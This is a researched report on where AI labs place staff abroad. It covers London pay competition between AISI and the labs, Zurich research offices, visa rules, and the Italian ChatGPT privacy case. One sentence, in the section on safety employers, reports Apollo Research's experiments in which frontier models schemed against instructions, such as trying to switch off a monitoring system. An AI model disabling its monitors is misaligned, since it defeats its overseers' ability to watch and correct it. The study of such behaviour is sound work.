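In early April the Financial Times reported that staff at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had drawn up proposals for Anthropic, ranging from a larger London office to a dual listing, in which the company would sell shares on a British exchange as well as an American one. The newspaper's sources said that Downing Street supported the plan and that officials would present it to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, when he visited in late May. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*, Engadget's *The UK government reportedly wants Anthropic to expand its presence in London* and many other articles repeated the story.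 They all rely on the Financial Times report and its unnamed sources, so they don't independently confirm it.

Peter Kyle, the business secretary, told the Financial Times on the record that Anthropic was one of several companies the government was talking to, and he promoted the taskforce he had set up to attract talent and investment. His remarks, which Claw Times reproduced, did not confirm any particular offer. A government official called the dual listing "the dream" but admitted it was unlikely. Another of the newspaper's sources, quoted by PYMNTS, called it "aspirational".

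A London listing would have given Britain more than an office does, because listed companies must promptly disclose anything likely to move their share price. It would also have been a much bigger concession than renting a building the company already wanted.

Anthropic confirmed the lease. White cited customers, "an exceptional pool of AI talent" and British institutions "that understand what's at stake with AI safety" as reasons for it, and the company said it would work more closely with AISI. Her published statement did not mention the Pentagon or any British offer.

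### Whether the dispute caused the expansion

The timing makes it hard to credit British officials with the lease. They planned to put their proposals to Amodei in late May, but Anthropic had already confirmed its choice of building on 16 April. Leases of this size usually take months to negotiate, so the search may well have begun before the Pentagon dispute became public. Officials could have made informal approaches earlier, but no published evidence shows that they did.

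Anthropic was also expanding across Europe before the dispute. It announced offices in Paris and Munich in November 2025. A month later it was looking for around 25,000 square feet in Dublin, and OpenAI for a similar amount, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Seek More Office Space to Expand in Europe* (2025). OpenAI, which had no such dispute with the Pentagon, also took a large building in the same part of London in the same week.

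Anthropic's expansion in New York also suggests that it was not trying to get away from Washington. In July 2026 it announced that it would lease a 16-storey building in Manhattan and double its New York staff to 1,000 within the year, according to TMTPost's *消息称Anthropic扩张美国纽约办公室，员工规模将翻番至1000人*. New York was already its largest office outside San Francisco. A London office would not have protected Anthropic from the designation anyway, since it applied to the company's products wherever its employees worked.

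Anthropic took London space for four times its existing staff there, while OpenAI took space for less than three times. Anthropic's rapid growth is enough to explain the difference, though the dispute could also have contributed. Investors valued the company at $380 billion when the courtship became public and at $965 billion in a May funding round. The dispute may have helped more with recruitment. Google accepted the Pentagon's terms that same April, despite protests from hundreds of its employees, and a DeepMind researcher who objected could now join a company in London that had refused similar terms. No public figures show how many have done so.

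### The paused data centre

OpenAI announced its lease on 13 April 2026, four days after it paused Stargate UK. It had announced the project in September 2025 with the chip designer Nvidia and the data-centre builder Nscale, during President Trump's state visit. The plan was to install 8,000 advanced chips at sites in north-east England and eventually up to 31,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026).

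Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it would go ahead with the project when "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. The Next Web took the complaint about regulation to mean copyright, where AI companies want more freedom to train models on other people's work. OpenAI was implicitly offering an investment in return for a change of policy, a bargain that governments usually hope to strike themselves.

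Electricity prices and copyright may not fully explain why OpenAI paused Stargate UK. Bloomberg noted that the company was cutting its spending plans before an expected stock-market listing, and Computer Weekly, in *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*, suspected wider uncertainties. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*, reported that the company had apparently not visited a key site before announcing the project. If OpenAI was mainly short of money, or had never planned the project very seriously, a change in copyright law would not have revived it.

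Britain's electricity grid is an obstacle, though. Microsoft has withdrawn from another Nscale project, a data centre in Essex that grid officials did not expect to supply with power until the 2030s, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit*. Microsoft gave no public reason. The same article reported in October that Stargate UK was still on hold, and that OpenAI had not taken up the Nvidia chips it had lined up but said it was still exploring the project.

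The London office had no such conditions. Its staff cost little compared with computing, even at £2.3 million each. OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times figures repeated by Világgazdaság, and the British subsidiary's pay bill, including shares, was around 1% of that. OpenAI's London researchers can also use computers in the United States, so they lost little when the project in the north-east stopped. The company can rent computing in any country with enough power.

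The data centre would have given the British government more leverage than the research office. It would have been a large asset in Britain that OpenAI and its partners could not have moved if ministers later imposed rules the companies disliked. Researchers can resign, and the company can give up a lease, as Meta did at One Triton Square.

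## Who employs London's safety researchers

A safety researcher who leaves a lab in London can stay in the city and do similar work for the government, a non-profit, a university or another lab. Nobody has published a count of London's safety researchers. The available headcounts cover whole organisations, but they suggest that in spring 2026 the government employed more safety researchers in London than OpenAI and Anthropic did together.

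### Government, labs, non-profits and universities

The government's researchers work at the AI Security Institute (AISI). It had about 100 employees in May 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. AISI itself claimed more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations staff. Both figures exceed the roughly 90 researchers of all kinds that OpenAI and Anthropic had in London that spring. Google DeepMind may employ more safety researchers than AISI, but Google does not publish the size of its safety teams.

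AISI has an annual budget of about £66 million. Its American equivalent gets about $10 million, roughly an eighth as much, according to the Associated Press (2026). In October 2026 the British government promised AISI a further £120 million (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). AISI's funding is generous for a public body, but OpenAI's British subsidiary spent nearly four times AISI's annual budget on 110 employees in 2025.

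Apollo Research, founded in 2023, is the best-known independent evaluator in London. It tests whether models deceive the people who build or use them. In 2024 it published experiments in which several frontier models schemed against their instructions, for instance by trying to switch off a monitoring system. It has worked with OpenAI on training models not to scheme. Apollo depends on the labs' cooperation to study unreleased models, which limits its independence.

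King's College London and Imperial College have jointly trained doctoral students in safe and trusted AI since 2019. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, is also in London. In 2025 the technology secretary warned that it could lose £100 million of public funding unless it turned more towards defence. Its chief executive later left, and staff complained to the Charity Commission, BusinessCloud reported. Competition from labs had little to do with these difficulties.

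Training programmes supply people to all of these employers. MATS, which began in Berkeley and also runs in London, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for several months. ARENA, a London course lasting a few weeks, teaches the engineering skills that safety research needs. The London Initiative for Safe AI provides shared office space for such programmes and for small research groups. No public figures show how many graduates of these programmes stay in the city.

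### Whether labs drain the pool or enlarge it

Lab offices could hire safety researchers away from AISI, Apollo and the universities. They could also enlarge London's pool of researchers by training people who later move to a public body and by giving specialists a reason to settle in the city. Both can happen at once, and it is hard to tell which effect is larger because AISI does not publish how many researchers leave each year or where they go. Individual cases are therefore the main evidence.

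Several of AISI's leaders came from labs. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before she became AISI's chief technology officer. The prime minister made her his AI adviser in 2025 (Markson 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*), and she became AISI's vice-chair in September 2026. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, previously worked at DeepMind. AISI also recruits people at the start of their careers. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who runs one of its teams, joined AISI after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

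The Star reported that many AISI staff had turned down pay packages worth millions, and that some called their time there a "tour of duty". These accounts come from people who joined AISI, so they don't show how many others took higher-paid jobs elsewhere.

DeepMind did much more for AISI than the newer American offices have. OpenAI had only just opened its London office when the government was setting up AISI in 2023, so it can't have trained many of the first recruits. OpenAI and Anthropic may train later ones. Having a lab nearby also makes a temporary job at AISI less risky, because a researcher can go back to a well-paid job afterwards without moving house.

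Moves out of AISI are harder to trace. One founding member, Nitarshan Rajkumar, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years of work on technology policy (UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024)), but his resignation does not show that he left for a lab. Irving, one of London's most senior safety researchers, left without being hired by one. He announced in May 2026, in *Reflections on AISI*, that he would start a non-profit alignment organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area, and he gave family reasons for leaving.

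The most publicised move to a lab was by an official, Matt Clifford, who had helped to set up AISI. When he joined Anthropic in September 2026, he intended to keep chairing ARIA, the public research agency. A government department had approved the arrangement with safeguards, although ARIA buys Anthropic's products under a commercial licence. Within five days, after MPs objected, he announced that he would give up the post, staying only until 6 November (The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*). Nobody has alleged that he did anything improper. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy argued that such moves can weaken the government later, because the company gains detailed knowledge of its policy. That concern is reasonable but has little to do with whether AISI can keep its scientists.

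The AI Security Institute (AISI) listed eight openings on 12 October 2026. Four were general calls for expressions of interest, including one for research directors, and four were for specific jobs. Anthropic was advertising more than 40 London jobs in May (City AM's *London AI jobs boom as Anthropic salaries hit £630k*). AISI's short list could mean that few people leave, or that it had filled the posts it could afford. The Star called recruiting "a challenge" for AISI, and pay is the obvious reason.

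### AISI's pay ceiling

AISI pays a civil-service salary plus a "technical allowance", which is often more than half of total pay. The table compares AISI's pay bands with advertised pay at the Alan Turing Institute and for Anthropic's alignment researchers in London.

| Employer and post | Advertised salary | Date of advert |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute, research associate | £45,505 to £51,465 | August 2026 |
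| Alan Turing Institute, senior research associate | £57,000 to £58,482 | August 2026 |
| AISI, level 3 | £65,000 to £75,000 | June 2026 |
| AISI, level 4 | £85,000 to £95,000 | June 2026 |
| AISI, level 5 | £105,000 to £115,000 | June 2026 |
| AISI, level 6 | £125,000 to £135,000 | June 2026 |
| AISI, level 7 | £145,000 | June 2026 |
| Anthropic, alignment researcher | £260,000 to £370,000, plus shares | June 2026 |

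The AISI figures come from the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert, the Turing figures from the Alan Turing Institute (2026), and the Anthropic range from Built In's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. Apart from senior leaders, nobody at AISI earns more than £145,000. Anthropic offered a personal assistant in London the same amount that October.

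The pay gap between Anthropic and AISI is widening. In January 2026 Anthropic advertised the alignment post at £250,000 to £270,000, raising the top of the range by 37% in five months. AISI's maximum was already £145,000 in October 2025, according to an advert reproduced in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*. Since then AISI has raised the base salary at level 7 by £2,755 and cut the allowance by the same amount, which slightly improves the pension but leaves total pay unchanged.

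AISI's budget is not the main obstacle to higher pay. Raising 100 people from £85,000 to £260,000 would cost £17.5 million a year before tax and pension costs, about a quarter of that budget, and the increase would probably cost less because most of its technical staff probably earn more than £85,000 already. Treasury rules have long required special approval for public salaries of £150,000 or more, which may explain why AISI's pay bands stop just below that. Ministers would also have to defend paying a junior scientist more than the prime minister.

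AISI also competes with universities for researchers, and it pays well. A Turing research associate who joined AISI at level 4 would get a pay rise of at least 65%. If labs are drawing researchers away from AISI, AISI is probably drawing them away from universities in the same way, and a head of department may see little difference between losing a researcher to AISI and losing one to a lab.

### A junior researcher with two offers

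Suppose a researcher has finished a programme such as MATS, published a couple of papers, and applied to both AISI's Model Transparency team and Anthropic's alignment team in London. According to its advert, AISI expects to hire for that team at level 4. At the top of the band she would receive £95,000, made up of £44,195 in base salary and £50,805 in allowance. AISI would also pay 28.97% of the base salary, about £12,800, into her pension, bringing the package to roughly £107,800. The same percentage of her full £95,000 would be about £27,500, so the pension is much less generous than the rate first suggests.

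Anthropic's offer would start at £260,000, plus shares and other benefits. After income tax and National Insurance at 2026–27 rates, and before any pension contributions she makes, she would take home about £66,000 a year from AISI and £150,000 from Anthropic. The £84,000 difference is more than her take-home pay at AISI. The shares could widen the gap greatly, as shares did for staff at OpenAI's British subsidiary in 2025. They could also be worth little, since Anthropic's valuation has risen very fast and could fall.

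An early-career researcher would be lucky to get offers from both AISI and Anthropic in London. Anthropic asked for "significant" engineering or research experience and warned in its January advert that it was giving priority to its San Francisco teams, so London applicants might hear nothing back. She would more likely spend two or three years at AISI and then apply to Anthropic with better qualifications. AISI would then bear the cost of training her, and Anthropic would get most of the benefit unless she later returned to public work.

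### What changes with the employer

Labs are better places to do some kinds of research. Irving mentions full-scale training experiments and work that needs complete access to the inner workings of the newest models. AISI promises its staff ample computing power and the chance to test several developers' models before public release, but its researchers are not told how the companies train those models.

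AISI can also do work that no single lab can, because several developers give it their models' reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working through a problem. Its Model Transparency team wants to compare how well these traces reveal what different models are doing. An Anthropic employee could not do the same study, because OpenAI has no reason to give a competitor its private traces. AISI has this access only while the companies agree to it. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model.

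Researchers' choice of problems also depends on their employer. Anthropic's January advert limited London hiring to two subjects: controlling models that might behave badly, and building badly behaved models to study them. London staff had to travel occasionally to the team's hub in San Francisco. AISI promises "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure", although it too has teams with set subjects. Irving argues that companies tend to pursue a narrow range of safety strategies, partly through groupthink, and that this range may not be enough. He once thought that most of the safety work he cared about belonged inside a lab, but now calls that view "a bad take". He had an interest in the argument because he was leaving to found an independent organisation, but he had also worked both inside and outside the labs.

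Neither AISI nor the labs give researchers complete freedom to publish. AISI publishes some of its research but shares much of it only with certain companies and government agencies. It has good reason to do so when the research shows how to make a chatbot give instructions for a biological weapon. Labs also restrict publication for commercial reasons. Carlini explained in *career update* that he was leaving Google DeepMind for another lab, Anthropic, because getting papers approved had become considerably harder.

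The largest difference may be who employs the researcher. AISI's staff are civil servants, and Parliament can demand answers from their managers. In 2026 the Business and Trade Committee complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that a meeting request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI has no regulatory power, however, so a researcher who finds a serious fault in a model can tell ministers and the company but cannot stop the model's release.

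Lab researchers answer to their company, and their shares give them a financial stake in its success. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, sold his Anthropic shares after joining the institute to avoid a conflict of interest, before the company's value rose more than two hundredfold. Owning shares does not always keep researchers quiet. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, while working as a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%.

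### Paying for research outside the labs

AISI also pays people who work elsewhere. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million and partners that included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud-computing business and public funders in Britain and Canada. Researchers at universities, non-profits and companies can apply for grants of up to £1 million and for computing time. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, and OpenAI's £5.6 million helped bring the fund to £27 million. The first round supported 60 projects in eight countries.

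This addresses the problem Irving describes, since an academic can use a grant to test an idea that no lab wants to pursue, without joining a lab. It does less for London, because much of the money goes abroad. A grant also ends after a year or two, and the researcher may then take a lab job. The fund is not entirely independent of the labs either, and would lose about a fifth of its money if OpenAI withdrew.

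The government has since adopted a similar arrangement on a larger scale. Its new AI Biosecurity Lab, a non-profit that will use AI to detect and counter biological threats, will receive £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic have together promised up to £200 million, according to a government text reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Most of the companies' share is computing and credits for using their models, which probably cost them less than the stated value and cannot be used to pay salaries. The lab will also recruit from industry and universities, so AISI will have another competitor for some of its specialists, this one funded by the government.

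### The squeeze on British start-ups

The evidence that American labs are squeezing London's start-ups mixes measurement, anecdote and opinion. Office space is the easiest part to measure. According to Constantin, AI companies leased 565,000 square feet in London in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025. This shows that the companies are growing, but not where their staff come from.

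In 2025 Anthropic advertised some roles at £340,000, while founders and recruiters told Sifted that European start-ups paid £90,000 to £200,000 for similar ones. Inc. Russia reported that by July 2026 Sifted had found 18 European start-ups, including the London companies Wayve and Synthesia, offering at least €200,000 for some posts. Sifted stressed that these offers went to a small group of senior specialists. The consultancy WTW put median pay for mid-level machine-learning staff in Britain at just under $100,000, so most of the market had not caught up with pay at the labs.

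HumanLoop, a London start-up whose software helped companies test and improve their AI products, is the strongest individual case. In 2025 Anthropic hired its three founders and most of its engineers and researchers, according to City AM's *Anthropic*. They stayed in the industry, but Britain lost an independent supplier of testing tools. In *Why London's AI engineers are worth £360,000+*, Mehan (2026) wrote that he had raised the minimum salary for engineers at his start-up, Jack & Jill, from £240,000 to £360,000. He added that American companies used to open London offices for sales and now came for engineers. His company sells recruitment services, so he benefits if readers believe good engineers are scarce and expensive.

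Critics argue that the labs have an advantage in politics as well as in pay. An opinion article in openDemocracy said that Clifford's contacts would help Anthropic win public contracts that British start-ups also wanted. It is too early to test this claim against the contracts.

Start-ups can at least respond by raising more money from investors. Non-profit evaluators and university groups usually rely on grants fixed years in advance, so they cannot raise salaries by half in one summer.

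## Zurich: offices opened around people who would not move

OpenAI and Anthropic opened offices in London to hire from a large pool of researchers, but in Zurich they opened offices for specific people they already wanted. In December 2024 OpenAI hired three Google DeepMind employees in Zurich and announced an office there for them at the same time. Anthropic did much the same for one person in February 2025.

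### A team that Google assembled

Google has had engineers in Zurich since 2004 and employed about 5,000 people there by 2024. The city's main attraction for an AI company is ETH Zurich, the federal university of science and technology. Google gave half a million francs to the university's AI centre in 2026, according to Blick's *Mit diesen Megalöhnen lockt KI-Riese Anthropic in Zürich*.

In 2020 a group of Google researchers published the Vision Transformer, a design that cuts a picture into small squares and processes them much as a language model processes words. The group included Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov, Xiaohua Zhai and Neil Houlsby. OpenAI hired Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai to work on multimodal models, which handle images and other material as well as text, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires three Google DeepMind researchers for multimodal AI work*. They were to lead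 the new Zurich office, according to a staff memo relayed in Greater Zurich Area's *OpenAI opens subsidiary in Zurich*.

Houlsby went to Anthropic in February 2025 to run its Zurich office (Davies, 2025, *Anthropic poaches Google DeepMind talent to lead new European office*). Anthropic's Zurich job advert, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Pre-training*, describes his team as helping to develop the next generation of language models and working mainly on multimodal abilities. Two rival companies thus placed the same kind of research in the same city because the specialists already lived there.

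### Gone in under seven months

In June 2025 Meta hired Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai, the three leaders of OpenAI's Zurich office, for its new "superintelligence" team. OpenAI, which had announced the office less than seven months earlier, confirmed that they had left, according to a Reuters report in DealStreetAsia, *Meta poaches three OpenAI researchers for 'superintelligence team'*.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that Meta was offering his staff bonuses of $100 million. The Decoder's *Meta hires two more leading OpenAI researchers for its superalignment team* (2025) reported that Beyer denied receiving one and said he would stay in Zurich. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI or Meta asked the three to move to California, so "would not move" is partly an inference. But Beyer was in a very strong bargaining position that summer, and he changed employers twice without leaving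 Zurich.

Switzerland lost little. At least one of the three continued to work in Zurich, now for another American company. OpenAI kept its office but needed a new reason to have it.

### What the offices do now

| Developer | Came to Zurich | Size | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2004 | About 5,000 staff (2024) | Engineering and AI research |
| OpenAI | Announced December 2024 | No public headcount | Research, with some government business |
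| Anthropic | February 2025 | About 20 staff (2026) | Model research, with a new sales team |

OpenAI's Zurich office stayed open after its founders left, though it seems to be hiring slowly. In early September 2026, one of OpenAI's 781 listed vacancies worldwide was for Zurich alone, a research post on understanding the data that models learn from. OpenAI was advertising a matching post in San Francisco. Other vacancies were open in several unnamed cities, which may have included Zurich. OpenAI has also advertised a job in London, Zurich or Munich managing work for governments outside the United States (*Strategic Delivery Lead, International Public Sector*).

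Anthropic is expanding much faster. It is renting 2,500 square metres in a former post office on the river Limmat for an estimated two million francs a year. Blick wrote that the company wanted to create 150 jobs, but Moneycab's *Presse*, which relayed the same newspaper investigation, reported only that the space had room for about 150 workstations. Anthropic would not comment. The workstation figure is safer, but even that may be a misleading guide to staff numbers, because staff need to be in the office only 25% of the time.

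The office is also expanding beyond research. Head Topics' *Anthropic expandiert in der Schweiz*, a weak source because it is an aggregator's summary, describes a new sales team for Swiss banks and drug companies, which Anthropic had previously served largely from Munich. Anthropic's job listing *Solutions Architect, Applied AI* supports this, since the Zurich role involves advising large companies before they buy.

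Neither office appears to do much safety research. Anthropic's newer Zurich adverts are for jobs in cyber security and in training its production models. OpenAI's September list included 12 posts for alignment or safety researchers, of which nine were in San Francisco only and three were open in two unnamed cities. Competition for Zurich's computer-vision specialists has brought work on model capabilities to the city, while safety teams have mostly stayed near headquarters.

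### An office opened to sell

By contrast, OpenAI's 22 vacancies for Tokyo alone and eight for Seoul alone included no research posts. They were for people who sell to companies and public bodies, answer support requests, run marketing, or help customers build software on OpenAI's models. Several Tokyo posts covered a single kind of customer, such as banks or government.

Anthropic's Milan office, which opened in May 2026, follows the same pattern. It was to start with sales, marketing and technical support for clients including the insurer Generali and the tyre maker Pirelli, according to CNA's *Anthropic to boost hiring in Europe after opening Milan office*. By contrast, Anthropic in 2025 described Zurich as a "small research-focused office" and planned to put most of its new European jobs in Dublin and London.

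If OpenAI's best salesman in Tokyo left, the Japanese customers would still be there and the company would replace him. A sales office is therefore more stable than a research office built around three people. It also gives a government a different kind of leverage over the company, which cannot take the customers with it if it leaves.

### Why a researcher might stay in Zurich

The people who run these offices speak enthusiastically about the city. In Greater Zurich Area's *Anthropic in Greater Zurich*, Houlsby praised its mix of talent, academic strength and quality of life, and mentioned cycling around the lake. The publisher is a regional promotion agency with a reason to present the area favorably, but his reasons are ordinary. Someone who has spent ten years in a city may have a partner with a career there and friends in the same field. Zurich, like London, now has enough AI employers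 that such a person can change jobs without moving their family.

Researchers in Zurich have little financial reason to leave. In spring 2026 Anthropic advertised research and engineering jobs there at 280,000 to 680,000 francs. The average for an AI engineer in Switzerland is about 113,600 francs, according to job-site figures quoted by Blick. The top combined rate of income tax is about 40% in the city of Zurich, compared with 45% in England and roughly 50% in California. Switzerland also does not usually tax private investors on gains from selling shares, which matters to people who receive much of their pay in stock. A few researchers could still earn far more in California, but most would need a very large pay rise to be better off after tax and San Francisco rents.

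### American visas and the $100,000 fee

American immigration rules make moving harder still. Congress caps new H-1Bs, the main visa for skilled foreign workers, at 85,000 a year for companies, and the government allots them by lottery. In spring 2025 about a third of entries succeeded. An H-1B holder's spouse usually cannot work until the holder is well on the way to permanent residence.

On 19 September 2025 President Trump signed a proclamation that required employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B petition. The immigration service later clarified that the charge applied to people outside the United States and generally not to those already there on another visa. A lab in San Francisco would therefore have to pay it to hire a foreign student from ETH on an H-1B, but generally not to hire one from Stanford.

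OpenAI and Anthropic announced their Zurich offices at least seven months before the $100,000 H-1B fee existed, so the fee cannot explain why the offices opened. Avoiding it would not justify keeping them open either. Anthropic would pay at most $2 million, once, to bring its 20 Zurich staff to America, and it will pay more than that every year in rent on its new Zurich building. The H-1B lottery is the bigger obstacle because a company cannot pay to avoid it, though a rule in force since early 2026 helps the labs by giving higher-paid applicants better odds. The H-1B rules are hardest on people early in their careers, because well-known researchers can often apply instead for an O-1 visa, which is for people of "extraordinary ability" and has neither a cap nor the $100,000 fee.

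The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, challenged the fee in court. In December 2025 Beryl Howell, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that the president had the power to impose it, and the Chamber appealed. Unions and employers had brought a separate case in California, and 20 states sued in Massachusetts. The proclamation was to lapse after 12 months, in September 2026, unless the president extended it. Employers had to plan much of their hiring for 2026 without knowing whether the fee would remain in force.

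An overseas office helps with this uncertainty. After a year working abroad for the same company, a manager or an employee with specialised knowledge can transfer to the United States on an L-1 visa, which has no lottery and is not subject to the fee. The employee's spouse can also work in the United States. Some researchers who join a lab in Zurich or London may therefore be working there until they can transfer to California.

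### What other governments offered

British ministers responded by promising to fast-track AI specialists and refund visa fees, as City AM reported in February 2026. The refund is worth much less than $100,000. At 2025 rates, Britain's Global Talent visa, for leading researchers and other leaders in their fields, cost about £6,000 for five years, most of it a health charge. City AM also cited figures from the accountancy firm RSM UK showing that visa applications from overseas technology workers fell 11% from the previous quarter. A single quarter's figure for the whole industry is weak evidence about AI researchers, but it gives no sign that the promises had brought a rush of applicants.

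Canada made a more direct bid, promising in its November 2025 budget a faster immigration route for H-1B visa holders and C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers. China announced its K visa for young scientists and engineers in August 2025, before the H-1B fee, though some press coverage presented the visa as an answer to Trump. It took effect in October.

Citizens of EU countries have been able to take jobs in Switzerland under a free-movement agreement since 2002. Britain ended free movement for them when it left the EU, so a German or French researcher can join Anthropic in Zurich without sponsorship but needs a visa to join it in London. Indian and Chinese researchers do not have this advantage in Switzerland, which limits their permits with an annual quota.

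### Where AI researchers train and work

The best local evidence comes from a very small sample. The Swiss newspaper NZZ looked at former doctoral students of the ETH AI Center, and Blick repeated its finding that seven of the 12 whose careers were public had joined American technology companies. The finding does not show where they live, and some may work for Google a few streets from where they studied.

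Larger studies suggest that researchers tend to stay where they have settled, including in the United States. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, traced 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the latest year alone. A large part of the decline therefore came before the fee. If both findings hold, American labs can keep the foreign researchers they have but will increasingly need offices abroad to recruit new ones.

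### A country without a general AI law

Switzerland was outside the EU and had no general AI law when it attracted these offices. In February 2025 its government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and amend existing laws where necessary, rather than copy the EU's AI Act. A draft was due by the end of 2026.

The evidence that light regulation drew the labs to Zurich is poor. Google came in 2004, long before any government proposed a law like the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic later went where Google's researchers lived. The companies also gained little legal freedom by being outside the EU, because the AI Act applies to models sold there wherever they are trained and largely exempts research done before a product reaches the market. Houlsby's team could do much the same work in Munich under similar rules. A company choosing between two cities with equally good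 researchers might still prefer the one with fewer rules, but the Zurich case doesn't show whether this happens, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have been choosing between cities.

Swiss courts, unlike Californian ones, can enforce a non-compete clause for up to three years if the employee knew trade secrets and the restriction is reasonable. The three researchers' contracts with OpenAI are not public. If they included such a clause, OpenAI could have asked a Swiss judge to delay the researchers' move to Meta.

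## Ireland and the European Union: where a company is established, and when that matters

OpenAI and Anthropic both have researchers in Zurich, outside the European Union, but run their European businesses from Dublin. Being in Dublin matters a great deal under the EU's data-protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because it determines which country's regulator takes charge, but very little under the EU's AI Act, because the European Commission supervises every developer that sells a general-purpose model in the Union.

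| | GDPR | AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| When a foreign company falls under the law | It offers services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour | It places a model on the EU market |
| Who enforces it if the company is established in Dublin | Irish regulator, working with the others | European Commission |
| Who enforces it if the company has no EU establishment | Every national regulator | European Commission |
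| Maximum fine | 4% of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The lead-authority rule

The GDPR applies in 30 countries (the EU's 27 members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), and each has its own regulator. A company that serves all of them could face 30 investigations into the same conduct. The lead-authority rule, also called the one-stop shop, prevents this for companies with an establishment in the area. The regulator where the company has its main or only establishment leads the oversight of any data processing that affects people in several countries. It investigates and drafts a decision, and the other regulators can object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all of them sit, settles the dispute.

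The other regulators can still handle a matter that affects people only in their own country, take urgent temporary measures, or act if the lead authority declines a case.

An Irish office gives a company a lead authority only if the office makes real decisions about how the company processes personal data, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab*. A company that made all those decisions in San Francisco could have sales teams in Dublin, Paris and Munich and still answer to every regulator separately.

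### Italy's case against ChatGPT

OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's regulator, the Garante, issued an emergency order that led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country. The Garante suspended the order on 11 April on conditions that included a public information campaign, and the service returned later that month.

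OpenAI registered a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Ltd, on 24 March 2023, according to the Rome court that later heard the case (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) notes that this was four days after the fault, but that the court made no finding about the company's motives. Registering a company takes some preparation, so the fault may have had nothing to do with it. Neither the subsidiary nor the Dublin office that OpenAI opened that September stopped the Garante from acting.

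On 15 February 2024, the Irish Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's establishment. CPO Magazine's *OpenAI Shifts EU Data Privacy Responsibility to Dublin Office* reported that OpenAI had changed its European terms and emailed users to prepare for this. In a notice dated 26 January, the Garante had already formally accused OpenAI of several breaches. It sent Ireland the parts of its case that concerned continuing conduct and kept those about conduct it regarded as finished.

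The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024 and announced the fine in December. It found that OpenAI had used personal data to train ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. It also criticised the company for poor age checks, telling users too little and failing to report the March fault. OpenAI also had to pay for a six-month information campaign across Italian media. The company said the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period.

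### Why the fine fell

OpenAI challenged the decision in a Rome court. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 Judge Damiana Colla annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the authority to make it. She did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board about companies that become established in the EU during an investigation. Under that opinion, an unfinished case moves to the new lead authority, and jurisdiction can change until there is a final decision. The Garante had lawfully opened its case in January 2024 but had not finished it when Ireland took over as lead authority in February.

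The Garante argued that the transfer rule covered only continuing breaches. The opinion concerned "mainly" such breaches, but the judge took that word to mean that the opinion could cover others too. She also objected that, on the Garante's reading, a court would have to examine the substance of a case to decide whether a breach was over before it knew which regulator could bring the case. Other national regulators had already sent their ChatGPT files to Ireland.

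*Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis by legal scholars on the European Law Blog, disputes the ruling. Because a lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment, the scholars doubt that Ireland could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI was established there. If they are right, the ruling took the case from Italy and left no authority able to punish that conduct. About a dozen regulators are investigating DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with no EU establishment. By the same reasoning, the scholars argue, DeepSeek could end all the pending cases over past conduct by opening an EU office and having it recognised a month before the first fine.

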